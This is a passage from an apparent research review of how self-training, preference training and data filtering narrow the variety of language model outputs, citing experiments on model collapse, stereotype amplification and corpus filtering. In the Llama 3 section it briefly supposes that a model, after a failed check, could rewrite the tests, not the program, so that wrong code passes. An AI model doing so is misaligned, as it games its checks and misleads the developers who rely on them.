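A verifier gives correct solutions the same score whether or not they are conventional, but people may prefer the conventional ones. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and others on this tendency, which the paper calls typicality bias. Human raters tended to prefer responses to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Even a reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would favor conventional answers.

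A slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, p₀. The best possible model under a KL penalty of strength β is then proportional to

p₀^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality/β)

If the model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time, a rater with this bias at α = 0.1 would choose the more familiar joke only about 51% of the time. With β = 0.1, the exponent on p₀ is 2, and training moves the split to 69% and 31%. With β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the exponent is 3 and the split becomes 77% and 23%.

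Nobody has established how much of the narrowing in real chatbots comes from this bias, but it can't explain all of it. Zhu and colleagues' model narrowed when only an answer checker scored its answers, and Kirk and colleagues' best-of-16 answers stayed varied across posts even though human preferences had shaped the reward model. Skobelev and colleagues also cite work from 2026 showing that preference training with a KL penalty can favor a narrow set of answers under common settings. In some model families, the largest loss of variety came during SFT, before any training on preferences. Typicality bias probably matters most for jokes, stories and advice, which raters judge mostly by taste.

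### What it costs to keep variety

A stronger KL penalty is the most obvious safeguard, since it holds the model closer to its more varied starting point, but it has worked badly in practice. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the summaries got worse and less varied. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty to a method that had none, pass@1 stayed about the same while pass@128 fell a good deal. The *Ring-Zero* team did need a penalty in the first stage of training, because without it small numerical errors built up until entropy collapsed and the rewards crashed. That result supports using a penalty for stability, but it doesn't show that a penalty preserves variety in a stable run.

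Changing which problems the model trains on has worked better. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tried stopping the weighted method early. They also developed a method that gives the most weight to problems the model rarely solves and, with their settings, no weight to problems it solves in at least four of eight attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two hard tests.

| Training | OlympiadBench, 1 try | OlympiadBench, 256 tries | Minerva, 1 try | Minerva, 256 tries |
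|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Weighted, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Weighted, 10 passes | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
| Weighted, 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Ignoring mostly solved problems | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Compared with the full 20 passes, the new method lowered single-try accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points and recovered all the lost coverage. Early stopping lowered accuracy by a similar amount and recovered less coverage, but it saves computing time. The new method still has to generate answers to the problems it ignores in order to identify them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested these methods only on models of about 7 billion parameters and with one set of training problems.

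Other methods reward variety directly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, add a separate entropy term to preference training. They illustrate the lack of variety with three sampled responses to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. All three were about a Dr. Amelia with an elderly or ailing relative.

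A KL penalty already contains an entropy term, and the extra entropy term increases its weight. Doubling that weight would move two equally rewarded answers from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. But bad answers also become more likely unless the reward model gives them lower scores. Without a lower score, an answer that was one ten-thousandth as likely as the usual answer would become one-hundredth as likely. Zhu and colleagues make a similar criticism of entropy bonuses in RL, which make likely tokens less probable even when they are right and implausible tokens more probable. They used a very small bonus in all their runs, and it didn't stop entropy from falling when the model learned only from correct answers.

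Skobelev and colleagues list several modified SFT objectives that protect variety, including one by Klypa and Cherednichenko. Skobelev and colleagues' own results suggest that ordinary SFT can also protect variety if the developer has enough varied human data, though this may be more expensive. Developers can also change how they select responses. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that keeps responses that are both good and rare.

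Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several different responses and a probability for each, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model must generate about five times as much text for five stories as for one, and the probabilities it states may be wrong.

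This works because training can narrow what a model tends to write more than what it knows. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes the point in its title. A model may describe the range of public opinion fairly well but give nearly the same answer each time it answers as a single respondent. Raising the temperature helps less because it only flattens probabilities that training has already made very unequal. When Yue and colleagues raised it until a trained model's entropy matched the original's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the original when both had many tries.

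### When narrowing does harm

Someone who asks a chatbot for a sum needs only one right answer, so it doesn't matter if the model always gives it in the same way. In Zhu and colleagues' test on MATH, the model trained only on its own correct answers scored 11 points higher with one try per problem, even though its answers had lost the most variety.

The same model is a bad choice for search. A program that looks for a proof or working code can make hundreds of attempts and use a checker to find one that succeeds, so pass@256 is close to what its user gets. The model's pass@256 was 5.7 points lower after training than before. The version from before training loses this advantage if nothing can check the answers, because the user can't pick out the correct one. Kirk and colleagues recommend considering SFT without RL when variety is needed, such as for story writing or red-teaming (searching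 for inputs that make a model misbehave).

Contested questions may have no single right answer. A model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce their disagreements, and one that always gives the most common view is wrong about everyone else. Losing diversity can also stop a model from adapting to the person it is talking to. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, a 2026 paper on learning users' preferences through questions, a model trained with GRPO asked eight users the same three questions in the same order, even though they wanted different things from an explanation. An engineer, for example, wanted technical depth, while an artist wanted analogies.

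Developers also need variety for the next round of training. If a model makes the same mistake in all eight attempts at a problem, developers have no correct answer to keep, and the model learns nothing from those attempts under GRPO because all eight have the same score.

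## What many rounds do in language models

The second premise of the case for degradation is that losses of variety accumulate over rounds, which would make the loss in any one round matter much more. Meta encountered a version of this problem in 2023 while building its Llama 2 chat models.

### A chatbot that got worse at rhyming

Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chatbot. In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the chatbot on the highest-scoring ones. Only the last version added reinforcement learning. Meta also collected new human comparisons every week, more than a million in all, and used them to update the reward model so it would stay accurate on the chatbot's newest answers.

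The team trained the third version only on selected answers from the second. This version was better overall but worse than earlier ones at writing poems with rhyming lines, which the team noticed by reading the outputs. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and reported that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. Meta published no figures for either the decline in rhyming or its recovery.

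Suppose the first version's best poem scores 0.9 and the latest version's best scores only 0.7. If the developer chooses only among the latest answers, the model trains on the weaker poem, and its next poems may be weaker still. Keeping old answers in the pool lets the model train on the better poem instead. *DIVE* (2025) describes a method for repeated preference training that also draws on answers from every earlier round, but does so to preserve variety.

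The rhyming case is an anecdote about one skill, and its cause is uncertain. Meta suggested looking into forgetting, which can happen even if the judge doesn't narrow the model's responses. But the case does show that a chatbot can lose a skill while its overall performance improves.

### Llama 3 and its own code

Meta trained the chat version of Llama 3 in six rounds in 2024. In each round, it collected new human comparisons, drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the previous round's best model, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, but mostly used the latest ones for preference training. Some of the data in early rounds had problems such as too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so Meta used fixed rules to remove or rebalance those examples.

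Programming gave the clearest evidence about training a model on its own outputs. The two smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, improved a lot when they trained on code from a larger model. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had no larger model to learn from, and training it on its own code didn't help and could even make it worse.

Meta then added feedback from running the code. The model wrote a solution to a programming problem, and software checked it for syntax errors and other common faults. The model also wrote tests, and the software ran them on the solution. If anything failed, the model was given the error messages and tried again. Only exchanges that eventually passed every check entered the training data, which came to about a million examples. In about 20% of cases, the first solution was wrong and the model corrected it.

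Meta repeated this over several rounds and reported that each improved model produced better data for the next, but it gave no scores by round. Running a program can reveal errors that another sample from the same model would not. But after a failure, the model could change the tests instead of the program, so a wrong program could pass if the tests contained the same mistake.

### Fifty generations without a judge

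Loops without a judge show the effect of repetition alone. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, ran such loops for 50 generations with a language model of about 10.6 million parameters. The model wrote logical expressions such as "not ( True and False )", which a computer can evaluate. All 10,000 expressions in the original data evaluated to True, so the team counted a new expression as correct if it also evaluated to True.

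In each generation, the team trained a new model from scratch and had it write 10,000 expressions at a temperature of 0.8. They measured variety as the average number of token changes needed to turn one expression into another. How fast variety fell depended on what else was in the training data.

| Training data for each new generation | Variety lost after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 100% |
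| 90% of the previous dataset, 10% new output | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and each generation's output | 30% |
| All earlier data plus new output | about 36% |
| All earlier data plus a new batch, 10% of it fresh original data | 22% |
| All earlier data plus a new batch, 25% of it fresh original data | about 11% |

Keeping old data slowed the loss of variety, as it did in the accumulation experiments, but variety was still falling after 50 generations. The team ran each of these loops only once.

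In the loop that kept no old data, variety fell steeply from the start, but the number of distinct expressions stayed about the same for roughly ten generations. That number then dropped below ten by generation 21 and to one by generation 39. A developer who only counted duplicates would have noticed the loss of variety late.

Correctness seemed to improve in the loop without old data, rising from about 80% of expressions in the first model to 100% by the sixth generation. Briesch and colleagues concluded that self-training might help with correctness, but their follow-up experiment suggests otherwise. When the original expressions all evaluated to False, the loop eventually produced only False ones. When the original data were evenly split, two of five runs drifted toward True, one drifted toward False, and two stayed even for all ten generations.

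The loop had only amplified whatever was already most common. A simplified calculation gives roughly the observed speed. If the model chose between True and False in a single step, a temperature of 0.8 would raise the odds to the power of 1.25 in each generation. Odds of 4 to 1 in favor of True would grow to about 69 to 1 after five generations, or 98.6% True. By the same process, a model that usually gave a particular wrong answer would give it even more often.

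### Stereotypes in repeated training

Social stereotypes are also common patterns that a loop could amplify. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with a small Qwen model and 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They trained the model on the human text, then for five rounds on biographies it had written. No judge selected which biographies to use, and the team discarded the old synthetic ones after each round.

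In some runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text was human-written. In others, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples. The team also compared training the latest model further in each round with starting every round from the same fixed model.

To measure bias, the team asked the model to choose between two professions, such as nurse or physician, for a real person. For each profession, they calculated how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women. The table gives the typical size of this difference across professions and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

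| Training data | Each round starts from | Gender gap at the end, points | MMLU at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, one round | – | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Human biographies, four more rounds | Latest model | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continued biographies, five more rounds | Latest model | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued biographies, five more rounds | Fixed model | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Whole biographies, five more rounds | Latest model | 13.5 | 24.6% |
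| Whole biographies, five more rounds | Fixed model | 18.9 | 37.3% |

Repeated training on human-written biographies lowered the MMLU score almost as much as training on biographies that a model had continued. Most of that loss therefore probably came from repeated training on a narrow kind of text, whether human or synthetic. The gender gap in accuracy, however, held steady with human text and grew in most of the synthetic loops. In the loop where the latest model continued real biographies, accuracy was 9 points higher for female nurses than for male nurses at the start and 43 points higher after five rounds.

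The apparent exception is the loop with whole biographies and the latest model, where the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then fell back to 13.5. The smaller gap is more likely a sign of damage than of recovery, because the model's MMLU score had fallen to about the level of random guessing, and a model that gives everyone the same profession treats men and women alike.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ordinary measures show any harm. The first round of continued biographies supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points and MMLU fell by only 0.2. They also note that perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training data. A model can get better at predicting its own increasingly uniform text without getting better at predicting human writing. The gap moved by several points between neighboring rounds, so the direction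 of the change is more reliable than its size.

### Filters that don't test the task

A filter doesn't prevent these losses if it checks the wrong thing. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, the current model answered a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 programs, and the next model trained on those.

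Two of the filters applied rules from outside the model. One kept programs that Python could compile, and the other rejected very short or repetitive ones. Two other filters used the model's own scores, keeping either the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to the model or the quarter that it rated highest. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in one try on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with thorough tests.

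| Model | Before the loop | No filter | Best outside filter | Best self-review filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every version ended well below its starting score. On a second set of problems, MBPP+, the unfiltered versions of StarCoder2 and Code Llama ended with higher scores than the filtered versions in the table.

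None of these filters tested whether a program did the requested task. A function that should sort a list but returns it unchanged will still compile. Suppose all correct programs and 80% of wrong ones compile. By the break-even formula for verifiers, which is only a rough guide here, such a filter can tolerate an error rate of up to 56%. Qwen2.5-Coder was wrong on 63% of its HumanEval+ attempts before the loop began, so even the first round of compiled programs it trained on would have included more wrong solutions than correct ones.

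Song and colleagues also proved that self-review stops having any effect once the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write. Training on the approved programs is then the same as training on all of them. In their clearest example, the model's ratings of its own code rose while the code got worse.

They conclude that stable training needs outside checks, but these results don't show that outside filters beat self-review. The self-review filter had the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. Their main comparison also lacks a model trained for just as long on human-written code. As the biographies showed, repeated training on a narrow dataset can cause much of the damage by itself, so part of the decline may not come from the synthetic code.

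### Gains from checked answers

Repeated self-training looks much better when the judge checks the answers. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues ran up to three rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and 64 programs for each of 2,342 programming problems. For each problem, the team kept up to ten solutions that reached the right final answer or programs that passed the tests. In every round, they trained the original pretrained model only on that round's solutions, with no human-written ones.

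On new mathematics problems, the largest model scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Most of the gain came in the first round. With a single round and three times as many solutions per problem, it scored 40.3%. The later rounds therefore helped partly because a better model wrote the solutions, not only because there were more of them.

In programming, scores on new problems fell in the second round, even though the model kept getting better at the problems it trained on. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since there were only a third as many programming problems as mathematics problems.

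The trained model didn't seem to have lost rare solutions. It beat the original at every number of tries the team tested, although its lead was usually largest with one try. When each model answered each question 64 times and the team took the most common answer, the trained model scored 48.8% on mathematics and the original 44.0%. The trained models showed no major losses on 23 varied reasoning tasks.

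This is a better result than Zhu and colleagues got from training only on correct answers. Their model could already solve 97% of its test problems within 256 tries, so its score could fall much further than it could rise. PaLM 2 was much weaker at mathematics. Restarting from the original model in every round may also have helped. In a comparison on programming, restarting worked about as well as continuing from the latest model on the task it was trained on, and substantially better on HumanEval, which the model hadn't trained for. So at least some of the damage from repeated training seems to build up in the model's parameters, and restarting can remove it.

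On about 5,000 problems that PaLM 2 could solve, training on one of its own solutions per problem also worked better than training on one human solution per problem. The team thought this might be because the model's solutions were closer to what it would normally write.

### More right answers and fewer ways to reach them

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for losses that higher accuracy might hide. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first round of training used the datasets' own answers. In each later round, they had the latest model answer each question 50 times, marked each attempt right or wrong against the known answer, and trained that model further on only those attempts.

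The team compared three methods. One trained only on correct answers, another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third alternated between the two. Accuracy rose for every model and dataset. For example, the alternating method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 61.8% to 72.8%. Accuracy usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. The reported gains are slightly overstated because they come from whichever round did best on the test.

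The best method depended on how good the model was to begin with. In all eight cases where more than half of the model's sampled answers were correct after the first round, a method that used both correct and wrong answers did best. In three of the other four cases, training only on correct answers did best.

The closer examination used only Mistral-7B. The team tested the version from the first round on the problems that the model later learned to solve. It could solve nearly all of them within 64 tries, so repeated training had mostly made existing solutions more reliable. The loss of variety did build up over the rounds here, with all three methods and in both right and wrong answers. Answers became more alike in wording and meaning, and the solutions used fewer different equations.

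The team then took models trained on grade-school mathematics and tested them on harder algebra problems. Training only on correct answers lowered the scores, as did alternating it with DPO. DPO alone raised them but also widened the gap in scores between the easiest and hardest problems. Wu and colleagues concluded that DPO had improved performance on easy problems at the expense of hard ones.

Their measure of the gap doesn't establish this by itself. It is accuracy on the easiest problems minus accuracy on the hardest, divided by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the measure would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, even though the model had improved on both.

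A loop that keeps every correct answer could still plausibly tilt training toward easy problems. With 50 tries, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 45 training examples, while one it solves 2% of the time supplies about one. Training then makes the easy problem even easier for the model. PaLM 2's limit of ten solutions per problem would reduce this imbalance from 45:1 to 10:1.

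### What lasting gains have in common

Improvement can continue past five rounds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became a strong reasoning model over roughly 650 rounds of RL, and Ring-Zero's single-try accuracy also kept rising.

Rounds vary in size, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much training a loop involves. One round for PaLM 2 could use roughly 50,000 mathematics solutions, about six times as many outputs as a round for R1-Zero. But over its whole run, R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million outputs, far more than PaLM 2 did in three rounds. R1-Zero also learned from its wrong answers, which helps preserve variety.

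The most successful loops have mostly worked on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The same model family can improve or get worse depending on the check, and Llama 3 improved once Meta began running the code it wrote. But a solution can pass a check on its final answer even when its reasoning is wrong. When Singh and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the correct answer before asking for a solution, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong steps, so they didn't use this method.

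A steady supply of suitable problems also matters. PaLM 2's programming scores fell when it kept training on the same small set, and it never solved about a third of its mathematics problems, so those contributed nothing. For Llama 3, Meta generated new programming problems from random pieces of existing code, and gave its human raters more complex prompts as the model improved. Meta also had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade code for correctness and style, and at first kept only answers with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because few answers to difficult prompts passed. Meta then had the answers to some of the hardest prompts revised until they passed, which returned more hard problems to the training data.

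Many successful recipes also use data or a model from before the current round. Llama 2's training reused old answers, PaLM 2's restarted from the original model, and the DeepSeek team mixed other data with R1's selected answers. This isn't necessary for improving a skill that a program can check, since R1-Zero improved without reusing old outputs. It matters more for skills that the check ignores, such as rhyming when a model is trained on mathematics.

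Training loops for ordinary conversation have no such program. Meta's chat models improved over five and six rounds, but people compared new answers throughout, so those results don't show how long a chatbot would keep improving with a fixed reward model.

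## What filtering a training corpus gains and loses

Developers begin selecting data long before a model writes its first response, when they choose documents for pretraining. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used research corpus, is strictly filtered. Simple rules first discard pages that are very short, repetitive or not in English, leaving a corpus called RefinedWeb. A small classifier then scores the remaining pages for quality, and about a tenth pass. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran these steps on a sample of Common Crawl and kept 2.1% of the text.

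Selecting documents, like selecting responses, raises average quality and reduces breadth. The trade-off is easier to measure with documents because researchers can train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare them.

### What good data buys

Filtered text usually produces a better model for the same amount of computation. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compares Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens selected from three web datasets, either by a filter or at random. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common benchmarks.

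The choice of filter matters too. A model trained on the corpus described in *FLUX* (2026) needed 34.4% less computation than one trained on DCLM's corpus to reach the same benchmark score, even though FLUX filters less strictly and keeps more text.

Developers can also rewrite web text before training on it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a study from Hugging Face and the University of Sheffield, generated over a trillion tokens this way. Models trained on text rewritten as tables, math problems, FAQs or tutorials consistently performed better than models trained on curated web text.

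A very small set can be enough for fine-tuning. In the best-known demonstration, *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human raters judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The team concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. The examples were varied as well as good, and the team found that variety helped. Developers have since moved to much larger sets, such as the roughly one million checked programming exchanges used to fine-tune Llama 3.

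### What repetition costs

A strict filter may leave less text than a large model needs, in which case developers train on the same text several times. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, for a total of about 2.28 trillion.

Four passes became a common limit because of Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models on repeated text. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its prediction error was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion. They estimated how much fresh text a repeated corpus is worth:

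effective tokens = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant they measured at about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth about 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

The 2023 formula can't describe cases where repetition makes a model worse. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) treated each repeated token as fresh but added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R · N/U, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty. For a fixed amount of computation and 500 million distinct tokens, the best choice under the 2023 formula was a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, while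 under a fuller version of the new formula it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The team trained both, and the larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in shorter training runs (up to 20 tokens per parameter) and after about ten in the longest. Under the 2023 formula, that drop would take about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong's main experiments used models with at most 361 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for large models.

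### When a weaker corpus wins

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of excellent text and a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and each ordinary token is worth 60% of an excellent one. The 2023 formula gives the value of training on each corpus alone, measured in fresh excellent tokens:

| Total training tokens | Passes, excellent corpus | Value | Passes, ordinary corpus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
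| 400 billion | 4 | 372 billion | 0.4 | 240 billion |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 777 billion | 1 | 600 billion |
| 2 trillion | 20 | 1,177 billion | 2 | 1,180 billion |
| 4 trillion | 40 | 1,489 billion | 4 | 2,231 billion |

The ordinary corpus catches up at about 2 trillion tokens. If its tokens were worth only 40% as much as excellent ones, it would catch up at about 4 trillion. But if repeated tokens lose half their value by the tenth pass, as in Chai and Xiong's longest runs, ten passes over the excellent text are worth only 550 billion tokens, and the ordinary corpus would already be ahead at 1 trillion.

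In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) observed this reversal in models that match images with captions. They used a standard filter to keep about 10% of 128 million image-caption pairs. When they trained on 128 million samples, including repeats, the filtered pairs gave 7.5 points higher accuracy than the full set. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair roughly 35 times, the unfiltered set was better.

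Developers can repeat good text more times if they adjust the training. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline worked better than one pass over RefinedWeb, which is about ten times larger. The result depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero to discourage memorization. With the usual setting, their 12.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.489 on a set of 22 tasks after ten passes, and doubling the setting raised this to 0.523. A model trained for one pass over ten times as much DCLM text scored 0.550, so new text still worked better than repeated text. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

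*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that in German, where good text is scarcer, training on a dense, high-quality subset for well over four passes still worked better than training on fresh random text.

Mohri and colleagues asked which corpus would produce the best model if computation were unlimited. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters, and trained models of different sizes until they stopped improving or the budget ran out. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped the 330-million-parameter model once training was long enough, perhaps because a scrambled page about France still mentions Paris. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on unfiltered text than on most of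 the filtered versions.

The computation needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the corpus. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the data with 670 million tokens, three with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion. Extrapolating to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimated that unfiltered text would outperform RefinedWeb at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run for which they cite an estimate. The threshold is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in corpus size, but filtering remains the better choice for any developer far below it.

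Labeling weaker documents may be an alternative to discarding them. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes labeling documents by quality during training. Keeping the weaker documents with their labels worked better than removing them, and the advantage grew with the amount of computation.

### Whose writing passes the filter

A quality classifier learns to recognize good writing from examples, which come from some groups of writers more than others. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier that favored pages resembling Wikipedia, web pages recommended by Reddit users, or books. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores didn't reliably match other measures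 of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary awards.

A modest difference in average scores can cause a filter to exclude much of one group's writing. Suppose two groups write equally many articles of equal merit, but one group's scores average half a standard deviation lower because its style is less like Wikipedia's. If each group's scores follow a normal curve and the filter keeps the top 10% of all articles, about 71% of the articles it keeps will come from the higher-scoring group. If it keeps only the top 1%, that share rises to about 80%.

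Language filters exclude far more text. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, the English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens. Separate corpora exist for other languages, but many are small. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, filtering one multilingual dataset leaves around 100 million tokens for languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. A developer working in those languages would have to train on the same text many times or use a weaker filter.

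Filtering can also raise benchmark scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting the high-quality text the filter was meant to favor. Mohri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Saada and others that found this when filtering with a quality classifier.

### Removing toxic text

Developers often remove insults and hate speech from pretraining data so that models won't imitate them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this filtering makes a model harder to correct later. The researchers trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives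 toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts. Lower scores are better.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After correction it was less toxic in every case, though SFT made only a small difference. With weak steering, its error in predicting ordinary text was almost the same as the clean model's.

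Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in ways that overlap with other concepts. If the internal direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless topic, moving one unit away from toxicity also shifts the harmless topic by 0.8 units. With a similarity of 0.2, the shift is only 0.2 units. In a toy model, the overlap fell as a rare kind of data became more common. Simple classifiers identified toxicity from the language models' internal activations more accurately when the models had been trained on 4chan.

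The benefit of steering was greatest at 10% toxic text and declined above that. The models were small, and the best share for a large one could be very different. Toxic training text would also be a liability in a model that people can download and use without correction.

Removing data works better when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtered models improved more slowly than unfiltered ones on the removed subject as computation increased, so the gap widened. Filtering is less suited to a model that has to recognize abuse without producing it. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

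### Mixing synthetic and natural text

If there is too little good text, a developer can generate more. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, to measure how much synthetic text helps. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages, either in a clear, encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines based on web text. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl.

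| Synthetic text | One third of the data | Two thirds | All of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pages | Reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text, given enough data | Similar, but slightly worse for larger models | No faster than web text |
| Textbook chapters | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens | Worse than web text | Much worse than web text |

A finer search found that the best share of rewritten text was around 30%. For generated textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small training runs and rose in larger ones. Rewritten pages may have worked better because they keep the content of real documents, while the generator has to supply most of the content of a textbook chapter.

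Part of the speed-up probably came from cleaning up poor web pages, which a filter could also have removed. The Hugging Face study's comparison with curated web text is better evidence that rewriting adds something filtering can't.

Kang and colleagues describe their evidence on model collapse as mixed. Rewritten text caused no decline at any scale they tested or projected, but they thought the losses from textbook chapters fitted the predictions of collapse research. In their fitted curves, training data with one third encyclopedic rewrites has the lowest eventual error, lower than web text alone. This doesn't contradict the theory in which even 0.1% synthetic data limits progress, because that theory's definition of synthetic data is broad enough that it would also cover unfiltered web pages. The experiments covered only one generation of training, so they can't show what would happen if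 the new models wrote the next corpus.

### More than one source

A larger generator doesn't necessarily produce better training data. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from the 70-billion-parameter version was no better and sometimes worse. The Hugging Face study found no benefit above 1 billion parameters. The gains may have stopped at different sizes because the two studies used different models and prompts.

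Generating data with several models could help if they omit different facts. If two models each omit 30% of the rare facts in a subject, and their omissions are independent, only 9% of those facts are missing from both. If the models learned from the same web pages and omit the same facts, the second model supplies none of the facts missing from the first.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tested this by dividing a dataset among several language models, which then trained on their combined output for ten rounds. Having more models slowed the decline, but only up to a point, because each model also had less original data to learn from. In Vu and colleagues' experiments, models that trained on each other's text became more alike, so the benefit of combining sources may fade if the sources also exchange data. Kang and colleagues compared generators one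 at a time and didn't test a mixture, so there is still little direct evidence for combining generators in large-scale pretraining.

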